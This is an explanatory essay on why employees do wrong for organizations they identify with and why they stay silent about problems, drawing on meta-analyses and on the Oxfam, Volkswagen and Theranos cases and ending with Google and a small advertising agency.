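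Identification has well-documented benefits. In Riketta's analysis, it correlated at 0.54 with job satisfaction, −0.48 with the intention to quit, 0.35 with voluntary help beyond the job description, and 0.17 with doing the job itself well. In 2017, Niklas Steffens and colleagues pooled data on almost 20,000 people and found a correlation of 0.21 between identifying with a workplace or team and better health. These figures give managers good reason to encourage identification, although some of the relationship probably runs the other way, since people identify more easily with an employer that treats them well.

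### When membership crowds out the rest

Janet Dukerich, Roderick Kramer and Judi McLean Parks described overidentification in a 1998 chapter on the "dark side" of identification. An overidentified person takes so much of her sense of self from the organization that she has little separate identity from which to judge it. She may conform too much, become inflexible, and treat outsiders with hostility. Samantha Conroy and colleagues reviewed the harms of strong identification in 2017. These harms include lower performance, conflict with colleagues, negative emotions and reduced well-being, according to Payne's *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons* (2023).

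Lower performance seems to contradict Riketta's figures, but moderate identification could help while very strong identification harms. In 2012, Lorenzo Avanzi and colleagues found a similar pattern among Italian teachers and court employees, whose workaholism fell as identification rose, up to a point, and then increased.

Researchers have no agreed score that separates strong identification from overidentification, and most studies of wrongdoing compare employees who identify strongly with their company to those who identify less. These studies therefore provide little evidence about the few who have almost no identity outside work. Those people are also the most vulnerable if the company fails them, as happened to employees at Digital who had treated the company as a family.

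### What counts as wrongdoing for the company

Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham defined unethical pro-organizational behavior in a 2011 article as acts that are intended to help the organization or its members function effectively and that violate core social values, laws or standards of proper conduct. Because the standard comes from society, an act can qualify even if everyone at the company approves of it.

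| Act | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A salesperson hides a fault to win an order for the company | Yes |
| A manager shreds documents to protect colleagues from investigators | Yes, because helping members counts |
| A salesperson passes on a wrong safety figure that she believes | No, because she made a mistake |
| An accountant steals from the company | No, because he means to help himself |
| An employee breaks the travel policy to reach a stranded customer | No, because she breaks only a company rule |

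In most real cases, loyalty and self-interest are harder to separate. The salesperson who hides the fault probably earns a commission on the order, and may not know how much that influenced her.

### Does identification lead people to do wrong?

Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, expected employees who identified strongly with their company to be more willing to do wrong on its behalf. They tested this in two field studies, surveying hundreds of workers anonymously. According to *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, an account from BYU, Bingham's university, the researchers were surprised to find that identification alone made no difference. Strongly identified employees were more willing to do wrong only if they also held strong reciprocity beliefs, meaning that they thought people should repay good treatment.

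Suppose two salespeople are equally devoted to a company that has treated them well. One regards her salary and benefits as fair pay for her work, and the other as kindness she ought to return. If the company would profit from a misleading brochure, the second is more likely to write it. This looks like misplaced gratitude, though Umphress and colleagues suggest that such employees may also expect a future reward.

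Mo Chen, Chao Chen and Oliver Sheldon found a more direct link in 2016, in three studies in China and the United States. In the first, employees who identified more strongly with their company reported more wrongdoing on its behalf. Moral disengagement, a way of reasoning that lets people act against their own standards without feeling guilty, accounted for the connection. In the second, the connection was stronger among employees who thought their industry was more competitive. The third, an experiment with written scenarios, gave better evidence that identification was a cause. Payne surveyed professional workers and found no evidence that identification predicts such wrongdoing, though moral disengagement did predict it.

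*Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants and estimated a small positive correlation between identification with a company and wrongdoing on its behalf, 0.19 after correcting for unreliable measurement. Identification accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in this kind of wrongdoing. That is small, but identification accounts for about as much of the variation in job performance, a benefit that managers take seriously. The relationship was stronger among men, while age and years at the company made no significant difference to it.

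A broader meta-analysis, *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), casts doubt on the usual explanation that employees do wrong to help their employer. Traits and attitudes that suggest a wish to help the employer had an average correlation of 0.09 with wrongdoing, compared with 0.33 for those that suggest self-interest. Seven of eight predictions based on self-interest held up, against two of eight based on helpfulness. The paper proposes redefining the behavior to allow for both motives.

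People who lie for their employers may typically be less devoted and more ambitious than the early research implied. Bingham cited Enron as a "high-mission, strong-values organization" that eventually suffered the consequences of its misconduct. But Enron is an odd example of selfless wrongdoing, because its top managers profited greatly from it.

But devotion and ambition lead to different kinds of misconduct. Chen, Sheldon and colleagues (2023) argue in *For the Sake of the Ingroup* that people who put the group first are less inclined to do wrong for their own gain and more inclined to do it for the group's. A company that selects for devotion could have very little theft but many employees willing to mislead a regulator. Its managers might mistake honest expense reports for proof of good character.

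### What people say they would do

Most of these results rely on a six-item questionnaire by Umphress and colleagues. For example, respondents rate how strongly they agree that, if it would help the company, they would exaggerate the truth about its products or withhold a refund from a customer it had accidentally overcharged.

People may not admit to wrongdoing for their company even anonymously, and they may not know what they would do. Employees usually rate their own identification with the company as well, which can exaggerate its relationship with wrongdoing, as in the studies of charismatic leaders. Surveys also can't easily show whether the identification or the wrongdoing came first, because someone who has already lied for her employer has a reason to decide that it deserved her loyalty.

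McHugh, Duane and Aamodt tried to get closer to real decisions in their 2026 conference paper, *AI, Uncertainty and Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior (UPOB)*. They gave 201 people three stories about companies developing AI, and each story contained two questionable decisions. In one, a start-up rushes the testing of hiring software to meet a deadline and then suppresses evidence that the software is biased. In another, a carmaker hides that its self-driving system puts passengers ahead of pedestrians.

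About a third of participants supported at least one of the decisions. Participants approved 78 of 603 decisions whose harm was uncertain, such as rushing the tests, and 66 of 603 whose harm was clear. That is 18% more in relative terms, but a difference of only about two percentage points.

Identification predicted answers to the questionnaire fairly well, as in earlier research, explaining about 12% of the variation. It explained only 3.4% of the variation in support for the clearly harmful decisions and was not significantly related to support for the uncertain ones. A sense of personal responsibility mattered much more, as people who thought every employee had a duty to question unethical practices were considerably less likely to approve.

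This could mean that the questionnaire exaggerates the danger of identification, but the study's design offers another explanation for the weak result. McHugh and colleagues measured how strongly participants identified with their actual employers, then asked them about fictional companies. Loyalty to a real employer gives someone no reason to lie for an imaginary one. The sample was also broader than the paper's phrase "technology professionals" suggests, since anyone who had a job and used technology more than once a day qualified.

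Better evidence would be hard to get, because researchers can't ask employees to hide real defects and cases become public only when somebody gets caught. The surveys and stories give a reasonable idea of which people find such acts acceptable, but a poor idea of how often people commit them.

### Four ways to excuse it

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how the excuses can work. From the mid-2000s, the company's engineers developed software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official test and reduced its emissions only during the test. The fraud became public in 2015, and by May 2020 it had cost Volkswagen more than $33 billion, according to Payne.

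Documents from the American criminal case show that employees called the software the "acoustic function", among other names. An engineer who might have refused to write cheating software could work on an acoustic function, and could discuss it in a meeting without anyone having to mention the law. Payne gives the example of an employee who misrepresents a safety risk and tells himself he is "selectively communicating" rather than lying. Euphemisms probably work best in companies with a private vocabulary, because no outsiders are there to ask what the words mean.

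If the company does good, whatever helps it can seem good too, and even a false report can look like a duty. *Egoistic norms, organizational identification, and the perceived ethicality of unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2020) proposes that some employees do wrong because they believe it is right, especially in departments whose norms favor self-interest. These employees feel no guilt that might stop them. Hiring people who share the company's values doesn't necessarily help. Parkinson's doctoral dissertation, *Relational Influences on Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, argues that a close match between personal and company values can increase this kind of wrongdoing, although that part of the work is theoretical.

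A threatening rival adds urgency. Volkswagen wanted to overtake Toyota as the world's largest carmaker, and it offered diesel as an alternative to Toyota's hybrids. Chen, Chen and Sheldon reasoned that in a competitive industry, identified employees think their organization's survival is at stake and find excuses for wrongdoing more compelling. An employee can also usually believe that the rival cheats more, which makes his own company look better. The excuse is stronger still if he thinks the rival would do great harm by winning, which is one reason to examine the belief at some AI labs that responsible companies should hold more power.

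Finally, people who have done something good may feel freer to do something bad afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants who had first been given the chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a man would suit a particular job better. Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies in 2015 and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. A 2019 reanalysis that corrected for unpublished studies that found no effect reduced this to 0.18 by one method and to about zero by another, so licensing may be much weaker than its reputation suggests.

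Doing wrong for the company could also earn this kind of credit. *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors’ work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies with 18,074 participants. Employees who did wrong for the company were somewhat more likely both to go beyond their duties for it and to misbehave in other ways (a correlation of 0.23 for each). An employee who has lied for the company may feel that it owes her something and pad her expenses. But the "other ways" included deceiving customers, which is often done for the company, so part of the correlation with other misbehavior comes from counting similar acts twice.

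Employees can also excuse wrongdoing by saying that the boss expected it, that product safety is another department's job, or that a customer who cared would have asked. None of these excuses requires devotion to the company, and people who dislike their employer use them too.

### Charities

If a good cause makes wrongdoing easier to excuse, we should find examples in charities. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues interviewed people who work in the sector and described an "NGO halo effect", in which an organization's moral goodness contributes to misconduct. They found three ways this happens. People justify a wrong by the mission, they consider themselves more ethical than others and so less in need of rules, and they naively assume that nobody who works for a good cause would do anything bad. The last may be the most dangerous, because it leads honest people to go without checks that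 would catch misconduct by their colleagues.

In 2011 the British charity Oxfam found that some of its staff in Haiti, where it was helping after an earthquake, had paid for sex. It dismissed several people and let its country director resign; he has since denied paying for sex. Oxfam announced the misconduct but didn't say it was sexual. The director then took a senior post in Bangladesh with another charity, Action Against Hunger, which later said that Oxfam hadn't warned it. One item on the standard questionnaire describes nearly the same thing, recommending a bad employee so that he becomes another organization's problem.

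*The Times* reported the story in 2018, and thousands of regular donors left within weeks. So anyone at Oxfam who had feared in 2011 that openness would reduce donations and hurt poor people was partly right. That made the excuse for secrecy much harder to resist than an ordinary company's worry about its share price. Britain's charity regulator concluded in 2019 that Oxfam's wish to protect its reputation and its relationships with donors had at times influenced what it disclosed.

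Neither the interviews nor the Oxfam case shows that charities behave worse than companies, which also hide scandals. An experiment by the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested the effect of a good cause more directly. They hired more than 3,000 people for short-term work and told some of them about charitable giving connected with the job. The number who shirked their main task was 24% higher among those who heard about the giving. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which doing good makes people feel freer to do wrong. But the workers cheated their employer, and had known it only briefly, so the experiment is better evidence of moral licensing than of the effects of devotion.

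### A defect in a device that saves lives

Suppose a company is about to launch a cheap home defibrillator. An engineer finds that 2 of the 100 units she tested fail after a night in a cold room. Fixing this will take three months. In that time, 1,000 people in likely buyers' homes will have a cardiac arrest, and a working device would raise their chance of survival from 10% to 30%. She believes in the device and does not report the failures.

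Her arithmetic is reasonable. If the launch goes ahead and 2% of the devices fail, 196 more people survive than if the company waits. But she could also report the defect and argue for launching with a warning to keep the device warm. If the warning put nobody off, 200 would survive. Hiding the defect saves more lives only if a warning would scare people away. If it scared away half the buyers until the repair was ready, 100 would survive, and her silence would save 96 more lives than the warning.

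That gain depends on nobody finding out. If people discovered the concealment and sales halved for the next two years, the company would save about 800 fewer lives, so a 12% chance of discovery would cancel the benefit of her silence. She has guessed at both the buyers' reaction and the risk of discovery, and she can't ask a colleague to check her guesses without revealing the defect. Two failures in 100 tests are also compatible with a true failure rate of 7%, or with a battery that gets worse as it ages. A customer who keeps the device in an unheated garage doesn't know that he should move it.

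Someone could invent numbers for which silence is the better choice, and a person who judges acts only by their results would have to accept it. But the engineer would still have to know that she was in that situation, and everything she wants inclines her to think she is. Some Theranos employees were just as sincere about saving lives, and their blood test didn't work.

She could test whether she is acting for patients or for the company by imagining that a competitor had made an equally good device with the same defect. If saving lives justifies her silence, it justifies the competitor's silence too, and she should hope that nobody there speaks up. If she would want the competitor to warn its customers, concern for patients doesn't explain why she is protecting her own company. She might answer that her company's success matters more because it is the more responsible of the two, but it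 has just launched a device with a defect that only she knows about.

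## Silence and psychological safety: Theranos

The engineer who hid the defibrillator defect was the only person who knew about it, but in real companies several people usually know about a problem, and each decides separately to say nothing. Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Some of its laboratory staff had serious doubts about the results long before the public did, but many of them kept quiet or left.

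In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken of New York University called this organizational silence, the widespread withholding of concerns by employees who think speaking up is dangerous or useless. One employee may keep quiet out of shyness, but when most of a department avoids the same subject, the cause is probably something about the company. Their *Sounds of Silence* (NYU Stern) cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

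Groupthink looks similar to silence from outside. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word in 1972 for a close-knit group wanting unanimity so much that its members stop examining the alternatives. In the extreme case, they have no doubts to hide. The two problems therefore need different remedies. A silent company already has the information it needs and only has to make it safe to share, while a company with groupthink has to bring in someone who thinks differently. Janis's own examples often mixed the two. He counted self-censorship among the symptoms of groupthink, and one of his main cases was the American decision to back the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who had opposed the invasion in writing, later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings.

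Psychological safety is a shared belief that people can raise problems or admit errors without being punished or humiliated. Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) distinguishes it from cohesiveness, since members of a close group may be less willing to challenge each other. Colleagues who have lunch together every day may still hide their mistakes. Psychological safety also doesn't require everyone to be pleasant.

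### Why people keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four remembered at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Fifteen mentioned the poor performance of a colleague or superior, 14 mentioned flaws in how the organization worked, and eight mentioned ethics or fairness. Most gave more than one reason for their silence.

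| Reason for keeping quiet | People, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or junior rank | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| An organization closed to criticism from below | 12 |
| Damage to relationships at work | 11 |
| Speaking would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Harm to someone else | 8 |
| An unsupportive boss | 8 |

Fewer than a quarter mentioned punishment, so employees can probably fall silent even at a company that fires no critics. Milliken and colleagues think being labeled a "troublemaker" causes much of the harm. Coworkers stop trusting the employee and leave her out of discussions. Her work suffers because she needs their help, and her poor results then seem to confirm the label.

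Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues also knew about the issue and felt unable to raise it. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others.

The 40 people were part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study of speaking up, in return for a chance to win a restaurant voucher. People with relevant experiences were more likely to volunteer. The 85% figure also includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, and about half of the students said they were generally comfortable raising concerns.

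People may also follow rules about speaking that nobody at the company ever taught them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied such beliefs in four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's notes on the paper, lists five of them:

- The boss will take criticism of a procedure as criticism of himself.
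- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson found that employees who stay silent don't always feel afraid. Sometimes speaking up seems "wrong or out of place". A friendly manager may therefore hear nothing because his staff learned the rules under somebody else. The rule that you need solid data before speaking up is especially harmful, because the first person to notice a fault rarely has enough evidence to prove it.

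Managers can still make a difference. In an experiment and two surveys by Morrison and two colleagues, people who felt powerless were more likely to withhold concerns, but much less so if they thought their supervisor was open to hearing them, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*

### Evidence on psychological safety

Edmondson surveyed 427 people from 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. They answered questions such as whether their team held mistakes against people. They also rated how often their team sought feedback, discussed errors and tried new methods, which Edmondson called learning behavior. Managers outside each team, who received its work, rated its learning and performance.

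Psychological safety varied considerably between teams in the same company, and members of a team tended to agree about it. Teams that felt safer reported much more learning behavior. Differences in safety accounted for 63% of the variation in teams' ratings of their own learning, but only about a third of the variation in outsiders' ratings. The lower figure is more trustworthy because different people rated safety and learning.

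Teams that learned more also got better performance ratings. When Edmondson controlled for learning, psychological safety had no significant relationship with performance. This fits her theory that safety helps only if a team uses it to find and correct mistakes.

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 people. After correction for unreliable measurement, psychological safety correlated at 0.31 with speaking up and 0.62 with learning behavior. Its correlation with task performance was 0.43 for individuals and 0.29 for groups.

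The performance figure for individuals is much less reliable than it looks. It was 0.54 in published studies, 0.19 in unpublished ones, and only 0.07 where researchers used an objective measure of performance instead of someone's opinion. There is decent evidence that people who feel safe speak up more, but much weaker evidence that this makes them better at their jobs. The benefit may come mostly from avoiding rare disasters, which would hardly show up in one person's output.

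Most of the studies also measured everything at a single point in time, as RealKM (2021) points out, so they can't show whether safety makes people speak or whether speaking without bad consequences makes them feel safe. A summary of *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* reports that all 217 studies reviewed relied on self-reports, and none observed behavior. This is a particular problem for research on silence, because someone who is afraid to criticize her boss may also be afraid to admit it on a survey.

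### What a mission does to doubt

Before she studied teams at a furniture company, Edmondson studied how nurses at a hospital dealt with medication errors. A nurse in one team told her, "Mistakes are serious, because of the toxicity of the drugs", and said that this was why nobody was ever afraid to tell the nurse manager. A nurse in another team at the same hospital said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial". Both teams were there to make patients well, but the importance of the work gave the first team a reason to report errors, while it presumably made errors more shameful in the second.

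People have a reason to speak up when they understand the mission as a duty to someone outside the company, such as a patient. But if they come to see the company's success as the mission, doubt looks like disloyalty. The battery chemist's managers, for example, might take her complaint about a fire as a lack of interest in batteries. That accusation would hurt more than being called a troublemaker, especially if she joined because she cared.

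Some of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees worked in places that treated disagreement this way. An accountant said his firm regarded people who left as traitors, instead of asking why they were leaving. A chemist at a biotechnology company said managers valued loyalty above everything else and promoted people who did an adequate job and never said anything controversial. These are only two people's accounts. Edmondson studied a single company, and Frazier and colleagues examined causes of psychological safety such as a good relationship with one's leader, but not a mission. Estimates of how often a mission silences people therefore still rest largely on arguments and individual cases.

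### What the Theranos device could do

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and soon left Stanford to run it. She hoped that cheap, nearly painless tests would catch diseases early, and spoke of a world in which nobody had to say goodbye too soon. In 2013 the company began selling tests to the public through Walgreens pharmacies. Investors put $945 million into Theranos and at one point valued it at $9 billion, according to *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* (Duffy and Gold, 2026).

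Theranos's own machine, the Edison, could run only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect substances in blood. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, said in its 2018 complaint that Theranos used its own device for about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered. For the rest, it used other companies' machines, some of which it had altered to accept very small samples, or outside laboratories.

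Commercial analyzers need more blood than a finger-prick provides, so Theranos diluted the samples it ran on its altered machines. If a laboratory dilutes a sample to a quarter of its original strength, it has to multiply the machine's reading by four to get the patient's result, which also multiplies any error in the reading by four. The diluted blood may also contain too little of the substance being tested for the machine to measure reliably.

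Laboratories check their machines by running samples whose contents they already know. Evidence at Holmes's trial showed that the Edison failed about a quarter of these checks in one month of 2014. Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director after regulators intervened, testified that he found the machines unsuitable for clinical use and voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results they had produced for patients. One patient testified that Theranos's results had indicated she was losing a pregnancy. She later gave birth to a healthy baby.

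### Separate laboratories

Holmes admired Steve Jobs and took Apple's secrecy as a model. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, wrote in *Bad Blood* (2018) that in its early years she discouraged the engineers building the machine from talking to the chemists developing the tests. When a test failed, neither group could easily tell whose work was at fault.

Theranos later kept its commercial analyzers in a laboratory that staff called Jurassic Park, and its Edisons behind a locked door in another called Normandy. According to Carreyrou, a state inspector who visited in December 2013 saw only the commercial machines. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and secretly Holmes's boyfriend, had told staff not to enter or leave Normandy during the visit.

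These divisions left fewer people who knew enough to give a warning, just as Apple's left fewer who knew enough to leak. To recognize the fraud, an employee needed to know both how the Edison performed and what Holmes was telling investors. A technician in Normandy could see that the Edison kept failing its checks, but usually didn't know what Holmes was promising. Someone who prepared slides for investors didn't see the checks.

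### What happened to the doubters

Carreyrou reports that Henry Mosley, then the chief financial officer, objected in 2006 to demonstrations that showed investors a previously recorded result whenever the device failed. Holmes told him he was not a team player and fired him. Some of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had feared being described this way.

In 2008, two executives told directors that the company's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The board decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked the directors out of it and later fired both executives. Carreyrou also writes that Holmes once told employees she was building a religion and that anyone who didn't believe should leave.

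Erika Cheung joined the laboratory in 2013, soon after graduating from college. She saw colleagues discard inconvenient readings so that the Edison would pass its checks. When she complained to Balwani, she later testified, he asked what made her think she was qualified to judge. Balwani was using her inexperience and junior position against her. These were the most common reason for silence in Milliken and colleagues' interviews. She resigned in April 2014 after about half a year.

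Her colleague Tyler Shultz was the grandson of George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on Theranos's board. American laboratories must take regular proficiency tests, in which they analyze samples from an outside body the same way they analyze patients' blood. Theranos ran these samples on commercial machines. When staff tried some on the Edison, the results were quite different. Shultz wrote to New York's health department under a false name, and an official replied that what he described would be a form of cheating.

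In April 2014 Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani replied, belittling his grasp of mathematics and laboratory science, and Shultz quit. He had broken nearly all the unspoken rules, although he did have data. He also had a direct route to the board through his grandfather, which few employees have, but his grandfather believed Holmes.

The company put more pressure on Tyler Shultz and Cheung after they left, once it suspected they were talking to Carreyrou. In 2015, Shultz went to his grandfather's house to discuss the matter and found two of Theranos's lawyers waiting upstairs with a restraining order and a demand that he name Carreyrou's other sources. He refused to sign what they wanted, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defense. A man handed Cheung a letter threatening a lawsuit. It was addressed to a colleague's home where she was staying temporarily, and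 she concluded that someone had been following her.

Theranos could reasonably say that both had signed confidentiality agreements and that it had trade secrets to protect. At her trial, Holmes cited trade secrets as her reason for hiding the company's use of altered commercial machines. But she also said she wished the company had listened to Cheung.

### How the silence ended

Carreyrou started with a tip from a pathologist who wrote a blog, then persuaded former employees to talk. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director until late 2014, was an important source. The *Journal*'s first article, published in October 2015, reported that Theranos was using the Edison for only 15 tests at the end of 2014 and that some employees doubted its accuracy.

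By then Cheung had written to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. In her September 2015 complaint she told inspectors what to look for, and they visited the company's laboratory in Newark, California, that month. In January 2016 the agency announced that problems there posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". That July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos closed in 2018.

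The regulator and the newspaper could each do things the other couldn't. Carreyrou could protect his sources and tell the public, but Theranos could deny what he wrote, and at first it did. Inspectors could enter the laboratory and demand its records, but the earlier inspection had achieved nothing because nobody had told the inspector about the other room.

Carreyrou relied heavily on former employees, who may exaggerate the faults of a company they dislike. But the inspectors' findings, the company's emails and testimony under oath supported the main points.

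### Convictions and appeals

In March 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, Holmes and Balwani of raising more than $700 million by fraud. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the claims, paid $500,000 and gave up voting control of the company. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against her and Balwani that June.

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiracy to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them. It acquitted her of the four charges about patients and could not agree on three other counts about investors. She received 11 years and 3 months in prison. Another jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those about patients, and he received nearly 13 years.

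On appeal, Holmes argued that the judge had allowed former Theranos scientists to give expert opinions without treating them as experts. In February 2025 the appeals court found that some of the testimony had gone too far but had not affected the verdict. It upheld both convictions and the order that the pair repay $452 million to 14 victims (Voreacos, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to shorten prison sentence for Theranos fraud*).

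Holmes has since asked President Trump to shorten her sentence. The Justice Department listed the request as pending in January 2026 (Reuters, *Theranos Founder Holmes Asks Trump to Commute Prison Sentence*, 2026). Her release date was then December 30, 2031. In September, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) reported that she could move to a halfway house in August 2027.

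### Did the culture cause the fraud?

Holmes could have told the lies that led to the convictions even at a company where everybody spoke freely about laboratory work. According to the SEC, she told investors that Theranos would earn more than $100 million in 2014, when it earned little more than $100,000, and falsely claimed that the American military was using its technology in Afghanistan. She also admitted at trial that she had put the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough on reports that Theranos had written.

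The board could not have judged the technology without help. By 2014 it included two former secretaries of state, a former defense secretary and retired military officers. It also had a couple of physicians, but nobody who specialized in laboratory testing. A specialist would have asked for an inexpensive comparison of the Edison with a standard machine, using the same patients' blood. But expertise alone might not have been enough, because from late 2013 Holmes held more than 99% of the votes and the directors could no longer remove her.

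Secrecy had a larger effect, because it prevented everyone else from making the same comparison. Theranos published almost no data that outside scientists could examine. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for criticizing weak medical research, complained about this in a medical journal in early 2015. Many investors accepted the explanation that the company was guarding its technology from large rivals.

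Fear is easier to see after people have left a company than while they work there. Cheung and Shultz objected within months of arriving at Theranos, then resigned rather than stay and keep quiet. The people who remained either had no doubts or had doubts but needed the job. Foreign workers who depended on Theranos for their visas had an especially strong reason not to speak up.

Many employees believed in the company, particularly those who never saw a laboratory result. Holmes said she believed in it too. Das testified that when he told her the Edison was unsuitable, she blamed poor quality control and not the machine. Her belief doesn't conflict with the verdict, because she could have believed that the device would one day run hundreds of tests and still have lied about how many it was running that year. Belief may even have made lying easier, since a lie about the present seems less serious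 to someone who is sure it will soon be true.

The culture therefore seems to have prolonged the fraud far more than it caused it, but prolonging it did much of the harm. The SEC's figure of more than $700 million covers money that Theranos raised between late 2013 and 2015, about three-quarters of all it ever raised. Two of the three payments for which the jury convicted Holmes of wire fraud, totaling about $106 million, reached Theranos in October 2014, six months after Cheung and Shultz resigned. If anyone with power had acted on their complaints that spring, those two investors would probably have kept their money, and thousands of patients would not have received unreliable results.

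The culture may also have helped cause the later lies. Misleading investors with a demonstration and firing the man who objected would have taught Holmes that she could do it again. Nobody can know whether she would have been more honest among people who could contradict her, but she would have had to give up sooner.

### Telling agreement from silence

Visible enthusiasm doesn't show whether employees agree or are keeping quiet about their doubts. After Carreyrou's first articles, Theranos staff chanted an obscenity about him at a company meeting. Some were surely sincere, but anyone who wasn't still had good reason to join in.

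Comparing what people say in different settings is more useful. A member of one of Edmondson's more open teams said that colleagues there raised disagreements in meetings, while people in other teams waited until afterwards and complained "in the hall". If a company's employees really agree, they will say much the same thing in meetings, in the hall, in anonymous surveys and after leaving the company.

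Suppose 100 employees vote on whether a product is ready to sell. Two say no when the vote is by show of hands, and 30 say no when it is anonymous. The 28 who changed their answers are a rough measure of how many employees stay silent about their doubts. If only two say no both times, either the product is ready or the company has groupthink. The company can't tell which from a survey, so someone outside it has to test the product. Surveys also fail if employees doubt that their answers are anonymous, as people at Theranos might have, since the company monitored their emails.

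Another sign is how much bad news reaches the top. In her hospital study, Edmondson found that the better-led nursing teams reported more medication errors, probably because they were more willing to admit them. Difficult work always produces mistakes, so a laboratory that reports none is probably hiding them. A rise in reports is harder to interpret, because it could mean more openness or more mistakes. A manager would have to count the errors independently to tell which.

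A visitor could also ask several employees, separately, who last persuaded the company to change an important decision and what that person is doing now. Where people agree because their objections have been answered, most will be able to name someone, and that person will often still work there. At Theranos in 2014, employees could have named people who had objected, but they would have had trouble naming anyone who had changed Holmes's mind and kept their job.

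## Stated values as a standard for judging managers: Google

Unlike Holmes at Theranos, Google's managers changed course after employees objected. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter that quoted Google's own values and opposed a military contract, and within two months the company said it would not renew the contract. A company that hires people for their belief in a mission can therefore end up with employees who use the mission to judge their managers.

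### What a company owes to its cause

Most employees expect things from their employer that no document promises, such as a fair chance of promotion. Researchers call these expectations a psychological contract. Thompson and Bunderson proposed in *Violations of principle* that the contract can also include "ideological currency", meaning that employees work partly in return for the company's commitment to a cause. A zoo that neglects its animals to save money breaks this kind of contract with its keepers, even if it pays them on time.

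People who feel cheated on pay tend to do less work. *Serving the cause when my organization does not* (Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) found a different reaction among 362 medical professionals at a hospital. Those who thought the hospital had abandoned its ideals brooded about it, reaffirmed their own values, and then worked harder to serve patients and improve their skills, for the patients' sake rather than the hospital's. The pattern was stronger among people who identified closely with their profession. Helping patients is a mild response, and the study doesn't show that such people also confront their managers.

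Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers, many of whom saw their work as a calling. Zookeepers who saw it this way were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for the work, and they held their zoo to a higher standard. Managers who recruit devoted employees should probably expect both the sacrifices and the higher standard.

### An advertising agency called Maverick

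Amy Edmondson and Sandra Cha saw a chief executive fall short of such a standard at a small advertising agency they called Maverick. According to Adam Smith, Esq., a blog about the business of law firms, they went there to study creativity in teams but changed the subject because many employees told them that the best thing about the agency was its values and the worst was that the chief executive kept breaking them. They published a short account in 2002 and a full article, "When values backfire", in 2006, based on interviews and repeated observation.

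The agency's chief executive preached openness, diversity, unpretentiousness and a sense of community. Employees read more into these words than he had intended, which Cha and Edmondson call value expansion. Some thought that a bad performance review, or any decision a senior person made alone, violated the sense of community. When the agency made four long-serving employees shareholders, one worker complained that the founder had set up a company without hierarchy, where everyone was "on the same level". Management said the agency had never worked that way, according to CFO. Edmondson and Cha reported in *When Company Values Backfire* (2002) that staff also thought the chief executive had decided to expand the agency out of greed.

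Chatman and Cha explain how this happens. Talk about values makes employees notice whether their own behavior lives up to those values, and then whether their leader's does, especially because he has power over them. Sooner or later he does something that seems inconsistent. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failings and character for other people's, so they decide he is a hypocrite. They don't say so publicly, because the accusation is risky, so he never gets to explain himself. They then see his next ambiguous decision as confirmation.

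The psychological bias in this account is weaker than textbooks suggest. Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies in 2006 and found almost no bias on average, although it did appear when people explained bad events, as they do here. Cha and Edmondson also studied only one small firm, and their theory assumes that the leader has good intentions, which some of Maverick's employees may have been right to doubt.

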